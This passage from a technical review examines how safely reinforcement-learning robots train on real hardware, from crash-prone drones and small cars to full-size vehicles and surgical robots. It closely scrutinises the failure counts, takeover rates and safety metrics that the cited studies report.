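This went on until a collision left the drone unable to recover. In total, the drone crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor locations over 40 hours of flight, or about once every 12.5 seconds.

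Labelling the images took little effort because the software marked the first part of each flight as safe to continue and the last part as unsafe, and discarded the images in between. A neural network then learned to predict from a single image whether it was safe for the drone to keep going straight. A hand-written rule steered the drone by running the network on the left part of the image, the right part and the whole. If straight ahead looked safe, the drone flew on and turned slightly towards the side that looked safer. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

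In six test locations, two of which it had seen in training, the drone flew further before colliding than one that steered by estimated depth. The ratio between their distances was largest near a glass door, where the first drone flew nine times as far (27.9 m against 3.1 m) because glass causes errors in depth estimates. Human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than both in four of the six locations.

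The drone learned from labelled images rather than by maximising a reward, so this was not ordinary reinforcement learning. During the random flights, it did not adjust its flying to do better. In a second stage, Gandhi and colleagues let the learned policy fly and collected the cases where it still crashed. This is closer to trial and error, but the network still learned from labelled images. The 11,500 crashes therefore can't be used to estimate how often a drone would crash while learning from reward.

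They do show that crashes can be cheap enough to be worth having. The team calls the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible because the hulls are cheap and easy to replace. Low speed probably helped too, as the trained drone flew at only about half a metre per second in the tests. The paper does not report how many hulls or motors the team replaced, or how often someone had to rescue the drone. Even a rough repair log of the 11,500 crashes would have given a much better estimate of damage per crash than the Berkeley Humanoid's two hardware failures in 38 falls.

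### A drone that flies faster as it learns

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, trained a 192-gram quadrotor to fly fixed paths as fast as it could. It started with a cautious policy from a simple simulator. After about 100 seconds of flight, its top speed had risen from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s, which increased its kinetic energy at top speed 13-fold.

After each stretch of flight, a computer on the ground corrects its physics model with the new data, then improves the policy inside the corrected model, starting from states the real drone has just visited. Each update takes about nine seconds. The drone mainly explores by flying the same path faster, so its early mistakes happen at low speed.

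A single number, $\alpha$, sets how long the drone takes to fly the path. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the speed and quadruples the accelerations. The system adjusts $\alpha$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{J}(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k}\Psi\big(\mathcal{E}_k(\alpha) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{th}}\big), \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\big(1+e^{\kappa z}\big)$$

where

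- $\mathcal{E}_k(\alpha)$ is the drone's predicted deviation from its path at step $k$.
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{th}}$ is the largest deviation that the team considers safe (0.35 m in its simulated tests).
- $\Psi$ is almost zero well below that threshold and rises steadily above it, with $\kappa$ setting how sharp the bend is.
- $\lambda_{\text{speed}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ weight speed against safety.

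When the drone follows its path closely, only the first term matters and $\alpha$ shrinks, so the next flight is faster. If the drone strays too far, the second term dominates and slows it down. The team tested this by adding a 60-gram weight and clipping the propellers. At first, the drone strayed much further from its path, but one model update removed most of the error. The drone then settled at a lower top speed than before.

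The drone can exceed the threshold, because doing so brings a penalty but isn't prevented. The threshold also applies to distance from the planned path, not from a wall. This matters because a fast drone needs more room to stop. A rough calculation from the drone's limits on thrust and rotation gives a stopping distance of about 2.5 m from 7.3 m/s, compared with half a metre from 2.0 m/s, including the 0.2 seconds it takes to tilt by about 67 degrees to brake hard at a constant height. The experiments avoided this problem by using fixed paths and a motion-capture system that gave the drone its exact position.

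Ren and colleagues write that the drone reached these speeds without human intervention, but they don't say how many times it crashed. Even if it never crashed, 100 seconds of flight is too short to rule out an average of one crash every 33 seconds, by the rule of three. The method allows much more aggressive flying than the certified quadcopter controllers, but it has no safety proof like theirs.

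### "Learning to Drive in a Day"

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater, to stay in its lane on 250 m of private road, with a person on board who could stop it. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car, though they note that in 2007 a team trained a real car to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles.

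The policy received a camera image and the current speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over. Maximising the total reward therefore meant driving as far as possible without a takeover.

The driver took over when the car left its lane and reached a position it could not recover from. The driver could switch off the automation by braking, accelerating, steering or pressing the emergency stop. An attempt also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then took about 10 seconds to steer back to the centre of the lane, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

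The exploration noise had to suit both the driver and the algorithm. More varied noise covers more situations, but a person can more easily anticipate noise that is weaker and returns quickly to its average. The team set the noise to halve every 250 attempts. After 35 attempts it had fallen by less than 10%, so little of the car's improvement during training came from weaker noise.

If an attempt ended for a reason other than bad driving, the driver could select "undo", which deleted the attempt and restored the policy to its earlier state. A common reason was that another driver wanted to use the road. Undoing these attempts is sensible for learning, because the car should not learn that it steered badly when someone else needed to pass, but it makes the safety record less complete. The deleted attempts include the moments when a partly trained car was closest to other traffic, and the paper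 does not report how many there were.

| Policy | Attempts in training | Distance in training | Takeovers in a 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 0 |

The learning car averaged 17.8 m per attempt with compressed images and 8.5 m with raw ones. A car that drove straight ahead without steering averaged 22.7 m per takeover, so the learning car did worse than that for most of its training. Each learned policy's figures come from its best result, and other runs may have needed more takeovers.

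The paper mentions no collisions, which is unsurprising at a top speed of 10 km/h with an attentive driver. The final test covered only 250 m without a takeover, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate as high as one takeover every 83 m.

### RACER: a speed limit that rises with confidence

A learning car with no driver on board needs another way to keep its early crashes gentle. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale off-road car to drive as fast as possible and counted each crash or rollover as a failure. Their method relies on slow driving usually being safe.

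A rare rollover hardly changes the average future reward, so RACER's value function predicts the full range of future rewards. The policy then maximises conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. As in Kahn and colleagues' method, several copies of the network are trained separately, and their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. The lowest predictions then largely determine the average over the worst outcomes, so the car avoids actions whose results it cannot predict, even if they have never led to a crash.

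The second safeguard is an adjustable speed limit. If the policy requests a speed $a$, the car drives at

$$v = \eta\,\tanh\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\right) + \mu, \qquad \eta = \frac{v^{+}-v^{-}}{2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{v^{+}+v^{-}}{2}$$

where $v^-$ and $v^+$ are the current lower and upper limits. With limits of 0 and 2 m/s, a request for 1.2 m/s goes through almost unchanged, while a request for 3 m/s becomes 1.96 m/s. If the upper limit rises to 4 m/s, the same request becomes 2.92 m/s. RACER raises the limit only while its pessimistic estimate indicates that going faster would pay off.

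The table shows the results on a real figure-of-eight course. The comparison method is Soft Actor-Critic without these safeguards.

| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 4 | 2 | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 3.32 m/s |

According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures on the real car by more than half, but a drop from four to two is exactly half. The drop is also weak evidence of an improvement, because if both methods failed at the same rate, RACER would still have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time. RACER had no fast crashes, which is what its speed limit should produce, but the other method had only two.

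The simulated results are much stronger, with five runs of 250,000 steps per method. Rollovers fell from 287 to 69 per run on flat ground and from 363 to 100 on bumpy ground, so the claim that they fell by more than half holds in simulation. Without the speed limit, RACER still had only 108 rollovers on flat ground and 152 on bumpy ground, so most of the reduction did not depend on the limit. The extra rollovers came mainly early in training. RACER also learned to drive at higher speeds than the other methods, despite its caution during training.

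Other teams have trained cars of this size directly on hardware, partly because driving policies are hard to transfer from simulation to reality (*ReBound*, 2026). In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a tenth-scale race car learned from scratch with a safety filter that steered it back to a safe path, so training could continue without interruption.

### Learning from takeovers

For Kendall and colleagues' car, a takeover only ended the attempt. It can teach a robot more than that, because the person also shows what the robot should have done. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in this way. A person watched each robot and took over with a joystick when necessary. There was no reward. Instead, the value function $Q$ learned to minimise

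$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2\Big]$$

over the steps in which the person was in control. Here $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_n$ is the action that the robot would have taken. The person's action thus gets a value near 1 and the robot's a value near −1. A further update spreads these values to steps without a takeover, so the robot can also learn to avoid the situations that lead to one. The policy also learns to imitate the person directly.

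The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 m wide while people walked around it throughout training, sometimes directly across its path. Training took 15 minutes, about seven of them under human supervision. In 20 tests of each skill, the robot always stopped for a person who appeared suddenly, but it failed to get past a fixed obstacle three times and a moving person twice. The paper does not report how many takeovers or collisions occurred in training.

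Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, applied a similar idea to a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The vehicle trained for 100,000 steps at 10 steps per second, which is 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two hours.

Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then became rarer. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complicated traffic, and by 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone. Li and colleagues plot the takeover rate but give no total and no count of collisions on the road. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a second experiment of the same length with the same kind of vehicle and route.

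In simulation, Soft Actor-Critic had about 7,940 collisions in a million training steps, and the supervised method had 32 in 50,000. The supervised method therefore had about 250 times fewer collisions in total, but only about 12 times fewer per step. A person was also driving for 30% of the supervised steps. When a person drove all 50,000 steps, there were 23 collisions, so the supervised learner was not far from the human level.

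### Carrying on after a collision

A mobile robot that bumps into something at walking pace may not need a person's help. In most simulated training, a collision ends the episode and the software moves the robot to a new starting point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let the robot stay where it was and try again. Each collision still carried a penalty of 10, and the software reset the robot only after a fixed number of collisions.

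With a budget of two collisions, the robot reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80% in at least 37% fewer training steps than under the usual rule of resetting after every collision. A budget of 50 did worse than the usual rule throughout training, because a robot stuck against an obstacle repeats almost the same collision and learns little from it.

In a variant that discarded near-identical collisions from the training data, the robot's collisions rose from 231 per run with a budget of two to 5,587 with a budget of 50. Wang and colleagues give no count for the usual rule, so the effect of the smaller budget on total collisions is unknown.

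All of this training was in simulation, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, and the team's physical robots ran only policies that had already been trained. On a physical robot, a bump could also damage the robot or leave it wedged under a desk. The idea could save many manual resets on a slow robot with a bumper, but it is unlikely to do so on a car.

### How much of this applies to full-size vehicles

Recent work on full-size vehicles mostly keeps trial and error off the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (comma.ai, 2025) calls learning from a policy's own real-world driving "costly and impractical" and instead uses a simulator learned from recorded driving. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) confines risky exploration to reconstructed scenes.

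The cars then drive with a policy whose training failures happened in simulation. In *MILER* (2026), two full-size vehicles used a policy trained on more than two million simulated episodes. At one episode per minute, that many would take almost four years of nonstop driving on a real road. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that learned by driving against copies of itself in scenes taken from driving logs, and then controlled a small fleet in dense city traffic. Neither project has a count of training failures on the road, because neither policy learned there.

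Takeovers on ordinary roads supply data for later training. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 of them from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after. About 69% involved navigation or lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles, so counting takeovers is a poor way to count near-crashes. Drivers also sometimes took over too late or when the car's plan was fine, so a method that treats every takeover as proof of a bad action would learn from the drivers' errors too.

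The team therefore shifted the drivers' corrections to earlier moments and trained a second network to choose between these and other possible paths. This raised the success rate in reconstructed scenes from 71% to 82%, compared with 75% for copying the drivers directly. The cars did not explore. The paper does not report how far they drove, so a takeover rate cannot be calculated.

The table covers the trials in which learning or data collection took place on the vehicle.

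| Trial | Vehicle | Exposure | Crashes | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Hobby drone | 40 hours | 11,500, on purpose | Not reported |
| Ren and colleagues, quadrotor | 192 g drone | About 100 s on each of two paths | Not reported | None |
| Stachowicz and Levine | Tenth-scale car | Not reported | 2 | Not reported |
| Peng and colleagues | Delivery robot, four-legged robot | About 7 minutes per task | Not reported | Not reported |
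| Kendall and colleagues | 500 kg car | 195.5 m and 298.8 m | Not reported | At most 11 and 35 |
| Li and colleagues | Campus vehicle, size not given | 100,000 steps | Not reported | Falling rate, no total |

The only crash counts come from a hobby drone and a tenth-scale car. The evidence from a car known to be full-size is less than 500 m of driving at no more than about 10 km/h, on a private road with a person ready to brake. The campus trial adds hours of exposure and real traffic, but it gives no totals, so it is unclear how often the vehicle came close to hitting someone.

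Small vehicles are still useful for comparing algorithms, since a method that constantly crashes a toy car is unlikely to suit a larger one, but they are much less useful for judging harm. If a tenth-scale car weighs 4 kg, it has about 22 joules of kinetic energy at RACER's final speed, while a 1.8-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 8,000 times as much. Stachowicz and Levine aimed to make failures rarer, not to rule them out, and they write that full-scale autonomous driving would need a true safety constraint.

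## Surgical robots: evidence from the bench and from simulated tissue

The tip of a surgical instrument moves slowly and weighs little, so it carries far less energy than even a tenth-scale car. It can still do serious harm, because it works close to arteries and nerves. A robot that explored inside a body could cause several kinds of damage:

- *Torn or crushed tissue.* Too much gripping force can cut off the blood supply, tear the tissue or damage it permanently, according to *Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation* (2026). Too little can make the robot drop an instrument.
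- *Damaged blood vessels.* Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, warn that a wire pressing on an artery can make it narrow or split its wall, which can lead to a stroke.
- *Entry into a forbidden region*, such as the space around the spinal column.
- *Damage to the robot*, whose thin arms often move by cables.

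The failures recorded in learning studies are much milder. Instruments touched 3D-printed blocks, a cable ran into an obstacle, and simulated arms left their permitted workspace. None of these studies reports torn tissue or a broken robot.

### Recovery RL on the da Vinci research robot

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. Safe learning matters on this machine because it is expensive and its arms are delicate. Its cables also make its movements imprecise.

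Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy learns to do the task, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. As in the method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a safety critic estimates the risk of each action:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is the discount factor. The term $(1-c_t)$ is there because a violation ends the episode.

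Before each step, the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if the critic's estimate is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

On the da Vinci, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55 and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of $0.55^3 \approx 0.17$, which is above $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is six steps away, the risk is about 0.03 and the task policy stays in control. With these settings, a perfect critic would trigger the recovery policy at most five steps before a collision.

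When the recovery policy takes over, Recovery RL records the action that the task policy proposed, together with what happened next. SafeExplorer's corrected gradient leaves such steps out, but Recovery RL treats the recovery policy as part of the robot's environment. The task policy can then learn that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. In a simulated task that involved pulling one block out from among others, the robot rarely succeeded without this relabelling.

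In the main hardware trial, the robot had to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching the printed obstacles. It started from one of two positions and received images of the scene from an overhead camera. A separate neural network used the robot's readings and joint positions to estimate whether it had hit something, so the accuracy of the violation count depends on that network.

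Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with two other methods, with three runs each. The first ignored the obstacles, and the second, a Lagrangian method, adjusted a penalty on the estimated risk. Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than both. The method that ignored the obstacles made no progress from the harder starting position. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the successes and violations of each run but did not state the totals.

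It does state that Recovery RL was about three times as good as the next best method on this measure:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

A ratio like this can be the same for runs that did very different amounts of harm. A run with 29 successes and 9 violations scores 3, and so does a run with 299 successes and 99 violations. The hardware comparison also left out four other methods that the team had tested in simulation, including a simple fixed penalty that they found surprisingly effective. It is therefore unclear whether Recovery RL would have beaten the best alternative on the robot.

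In a second hardware task, the robot had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the same two methods.

In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The team finds this encouraging because the critic could alert a person instead. In the obstacle task on the real robot, however, none of the violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had missed the danger, so it would not have alerted a person either.

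### Violations in the earlier data

Before the obstacle trial, the safety critic and the recovery policy learned from 6,000 recorded steps, of which 649 were violations. The team collected this data by placing the instrument at random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They gave the same data to the Lagrangian method, but not to the method that ignored the obstacles, which did not need it.

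These 649 steps were clearly constraint violations. They were training failures only if they did harm, and the paper reports no damage. But any account of how training affected the robot should include them, because its arm made those contacts, and deliberate contacts wear its cables no less than accidental ones. Recovery RL also depends on such data, since it did much worse without it in the simulated block task.

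Including the earlier violations can change the comparison. Suppose Recovery RL had 20 violations during a run and the Lagrangian method had 60. Adding the 649 violations in the earlier data would bring the totals to 669 and 709, shrinking a threefold difference to 6%. Recovery RL could also end up with more violations than the method that ignored the obstacles. An episode ends at its first violation, so that method would have to fail in 649 episodes to match the earlier data alone.

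There are good reasons to report the two counts separately. As with the staged failures in the USB trial by Shithil and Liu, the deliberate contacts may have been gentler than accidental ones, and several training runs can share the data. Fewer deliberate violations may also be enough, since Recovery RL still did well in the block task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18.

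### Guiding a cable with LS3

Recovery RL learns mainly from examples of what to avoid. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) also uses examples of success. Its premise is that a robot is fairly safe in any situation from which it has completed the task before, because it can do so again.

The method compresses each camera image into 32 numbers and learns to predict how those numbers change with each action. It then compares many short plans and looks for one that meets two conditions:

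1. The plan ends in a state from which the robot is likely to complete the task.
2. No predicted state has more than a 20% chance of violating a constraint.

The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again. If no plan meets the first condition, the software relaxes that condition until one does, so the condition is a strong preference and not a guarantee.

In the hardware trial, a da Vinci Research Kit held one end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without letting the cable or the arm hit an obstacle. LS3 completed the task more efficiently than the demonstrations it had started from. It also had fewer violations than two versions of Soft Actor-Critic, one of which included Recovery RL. Neither version learned the task. Each method had three runs, and the paper again shows the rates only as curves.

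The software detected collisions by colour in the camera image, so the count does not measure their force. The preparation included 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random attempts. Some of the random attempts may well have hit the obstacle, but the paper does not report how many.

The simulated results are less favourable to LS3. The table shows two tasks, with ten runs per method. A violation means entering a forbidden zone in the reaching task and knocking a block off the tabletop in the pushing task.

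| Task | Method | Successful episodes | Episodes with a violation | Violations per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | LS3 | 87.0% | 10.2% | 12 |
| Reaching | Soft Actor-Critic | 50.2% | 14.6% | 29 |
| Reaching | Soft Actor-Critic with Recovery RL | 47.3% | 14.2% | 30 |
| Pushing | LS3 | 64.8% | 10.7% | 17 |
| Pushing | Soft Actor-Critic | 42.5% | 3.3% | 8 |
| Pushing | Soft Actor-Critic with Recovery RL | 46.6% | 5.4% | 12 |

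Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the other methods had fewer violations than LS3 in the pushing task because they succeeded less often and so spent less time near danger. That can't be the whole explanation, because LS3 also had more violations per success.

### Checking a policy without running it

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated da Vinci arm to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. At each step, the instrument could move 0.5 mm forwards or backwards along each axis, or stay where it was. The reward increased as the instrument got closer to its target. The robot lost 1 point whenever the instrument left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Without this penalty, the reward was always between −1 and 0, so a single violation reduced the reward at least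 as much as being as far from the target as possible.

To find out where the trained policy was still unsafe, the team used *formal verification*, which checks a whole range of situations mathematically instead of trying them one at a time. Each of their 11 rules concerns one side of the workspace in one phase of the task. A simplified rule might say that near the left edge, the policy must give "stay" a higher score than "move left". The check then works like this:

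1. Take all the positions that the rule covers and calculate a range for each score. Suppose "move left" scores between 0.2 and 0.5 and "stay" between 0.4 and 0.9. The ranges overlap, so the result is undecided.
2. Split the positions into two halves and calculate again. In one half, "move left" now scores at most 0.35 and "stay" at least 0.4, so the rule holds there.
3. In the other half, "move left" scores at least 0.45 and "stay" at most 0.44, so the policy breaks the rule there. If the ranges still overlapped, the software would split that half again.

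The *violation rate*, here 50%, is the share of the checked range in which the policy breaks the rule. The table shows some of the results.

| Policy | Average over 11 rules | Rule for the side with the spinal column |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 27.0% | 91.4% |
| Trained with the penalty, after 400 of about 800 epochs | 39.3% | 32.0% |
| Trained with the penalty, finished | 3.1% | 24.4% |

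The penalty made the finished policy safer, and it still exposed the tumour about as well as the one trained without the penalty. It fully satisfied nine of the 11 rules. The average was 3.1%, but the worst result was on the side where a collision could do the most harm. The half-trained policy was less safe on average than a finished policy trained without the penalty, and on a real robot, half-trained policies would do the exploring.

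The violation rate can't be used as a failure count. Pore and colleagues call it an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule, but that holds only if the robot visits all parts of the checked range about equally often. A robot that spent most of its time in the unsafe 3% would break the rules far more often than the rate suggests. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the finished policy rarely entered the unsafe states. Pore and colleagues do not report how many violations happened during training.

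A check like this can also help choose which policy to use. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) describes a system that trains policies in a colonoscopy simulator and selects those that satisfy every safety constraint. This selection protects the eventual patient but does not make training safer.

### Why a workspace violation is not an injury

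A workspace violation means that an instrument has entered an area its designers wanted it to avoid. In the da Vinci trial with the invisible zone, the instrument could enter that zone without touching anything. Inside a body, an instrument a millimetre over the boundary may still be in empty space if the designers left a margin, but the same violation could also mean that it has hit the spinal column.

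A robot can also injure someone without leaving the workspace, for instance by pulling too hard on the tissue it is supposed to lift. Pore and colleagues deliberately ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour, so their violation rate would not include this kind of damage. Workspace violations are a reasonable measure of how often a robot enters places where it could do harm, but estimating the harm requires knowing at least the force, its duration and which tissue it acted on.

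### Measuring force on blood vessels

The studies that measure force in most detail concern the treatment of strokes, in which a doctor pushes a thin wire and a catheter through the arteries to remove a clot. Earlier work proposed 1.5 N as the force at which a vessel might rupture. (The industrial limits for contact with people are no help here, since they are for contact with the outside of the body.)

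In their 2025 study, Robertshaw and colleagues trained a simulated wire and catheter and penalised any force $P$ at the tip of the wire above 0.85 N:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.01\,(P - 0.85)$$

The force threshold was chosen because a human operator in the simulator had applied no more than 0.80 N. The penalty needs force readings only during training, so the finished system would not need a force sensor in the clinic.

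At 1.5 N the penalty is only 0.0065 per step, and the reward also falls by 0.005 with every step. One step at a force that could burst a vessel therefore lowers the reward little more than arriving one step later does.

In tests on two sets of arteries not used in training, the penalty reduced the average force from 0.29 to 0.24 N with one reward and from 0.27 to 0.24 N with another. The success rate fell from 93% to 78% with the first reward and rose from 88% to 96% with the second. The force never exceeded 1.0 N in these tests, even without the penalty, so they are not evidence that the penalty prevented any ruptures. The paper does not report forces from the 10 million steps of training.

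Forces are easy to record during training in a simulator. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) describes a simulated catheter experiment that recorded them at each of 600,000 steps. The paper defines both the mean and the maximum force, and the maximum matters more for a rupture. If a wire presses with 0.1 N for 999 steps and with 2 N for one, the mean is still about 0.1 N.

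The same problem affects the safety claim in Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*. In simulated tests, the mean force with the better of their two algorithms was 0.15 N, which they describe as 10% of the rupture threshold. The highest force in each attempt averaged 0.55 N, or 37% of the threshold, which leaves a smaller margin. Both studies also simulated the vessel walls as rigid, so they could not stretch or tear.

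A stricter approach is to set a limit on violations instead of a penalty. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026), acceptable violation rates in surgery may be very low, and standard Lagrangian methods can become unstable when the limit is close to zero. In PPO-Lagrangian, for example, the penalty shrinks only when the average cost is below the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero. Every violation then permanently raises the penalty, which may eventually outweigh the task completely.

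### Phantoms, animals and patients

The 2026 study by Robertshaw and colleagues also tested its finished policies on a *phantom*, a 3D-printed copy of a patient's arteries. A robot pushed a real wire and catheter through it under X-ray guidance. The two algorithms made 25 attempts each, and 18 of the 50 attempts failed. Most of these failures were harmless in themselves, such as running out of time or entering the wrong branch, but in three attempts the device left the phantom where a patient's aorta joins the heart. The team did not measure force in the phantom. None of these were training failures, because the policies had already finished learning.

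Some learned policies have operated on living animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. A robot trained to imitate them then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits. A surgeon supervised and told the robot when to start each next phase. The robot also had to pass five checks before it could switch on the cutting current.

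Yee and colleagues had first compared 31 candidate designs in a simulator to choose one. They stopped an attempt and counted it as unsafe if the instrument's shaft moved more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body, which can happen when the robot pushes hard on tissue. Designs that predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately tended to be less safe when controlling the simulated robot, so accuracy on recorded data is a poor substitute for a safety test.

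The rabbit study involved no reinforcement learning. The closest example that Yee and colleagues mention is an earlier project that trained policies by trial and error in a simulator, then used them on a live animal to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips. Exploration ended before the robot touched the animal.

No published study appears to have let a surgical robot explore on a living patient. Qian and Ren (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*, reviewed five years of research and found that few robots trained with reinforcement learning had reached clinical tests. Pore and colleagues explain that ethical, legal and economic constraints require researchers to train and validate such systems in simulation first.
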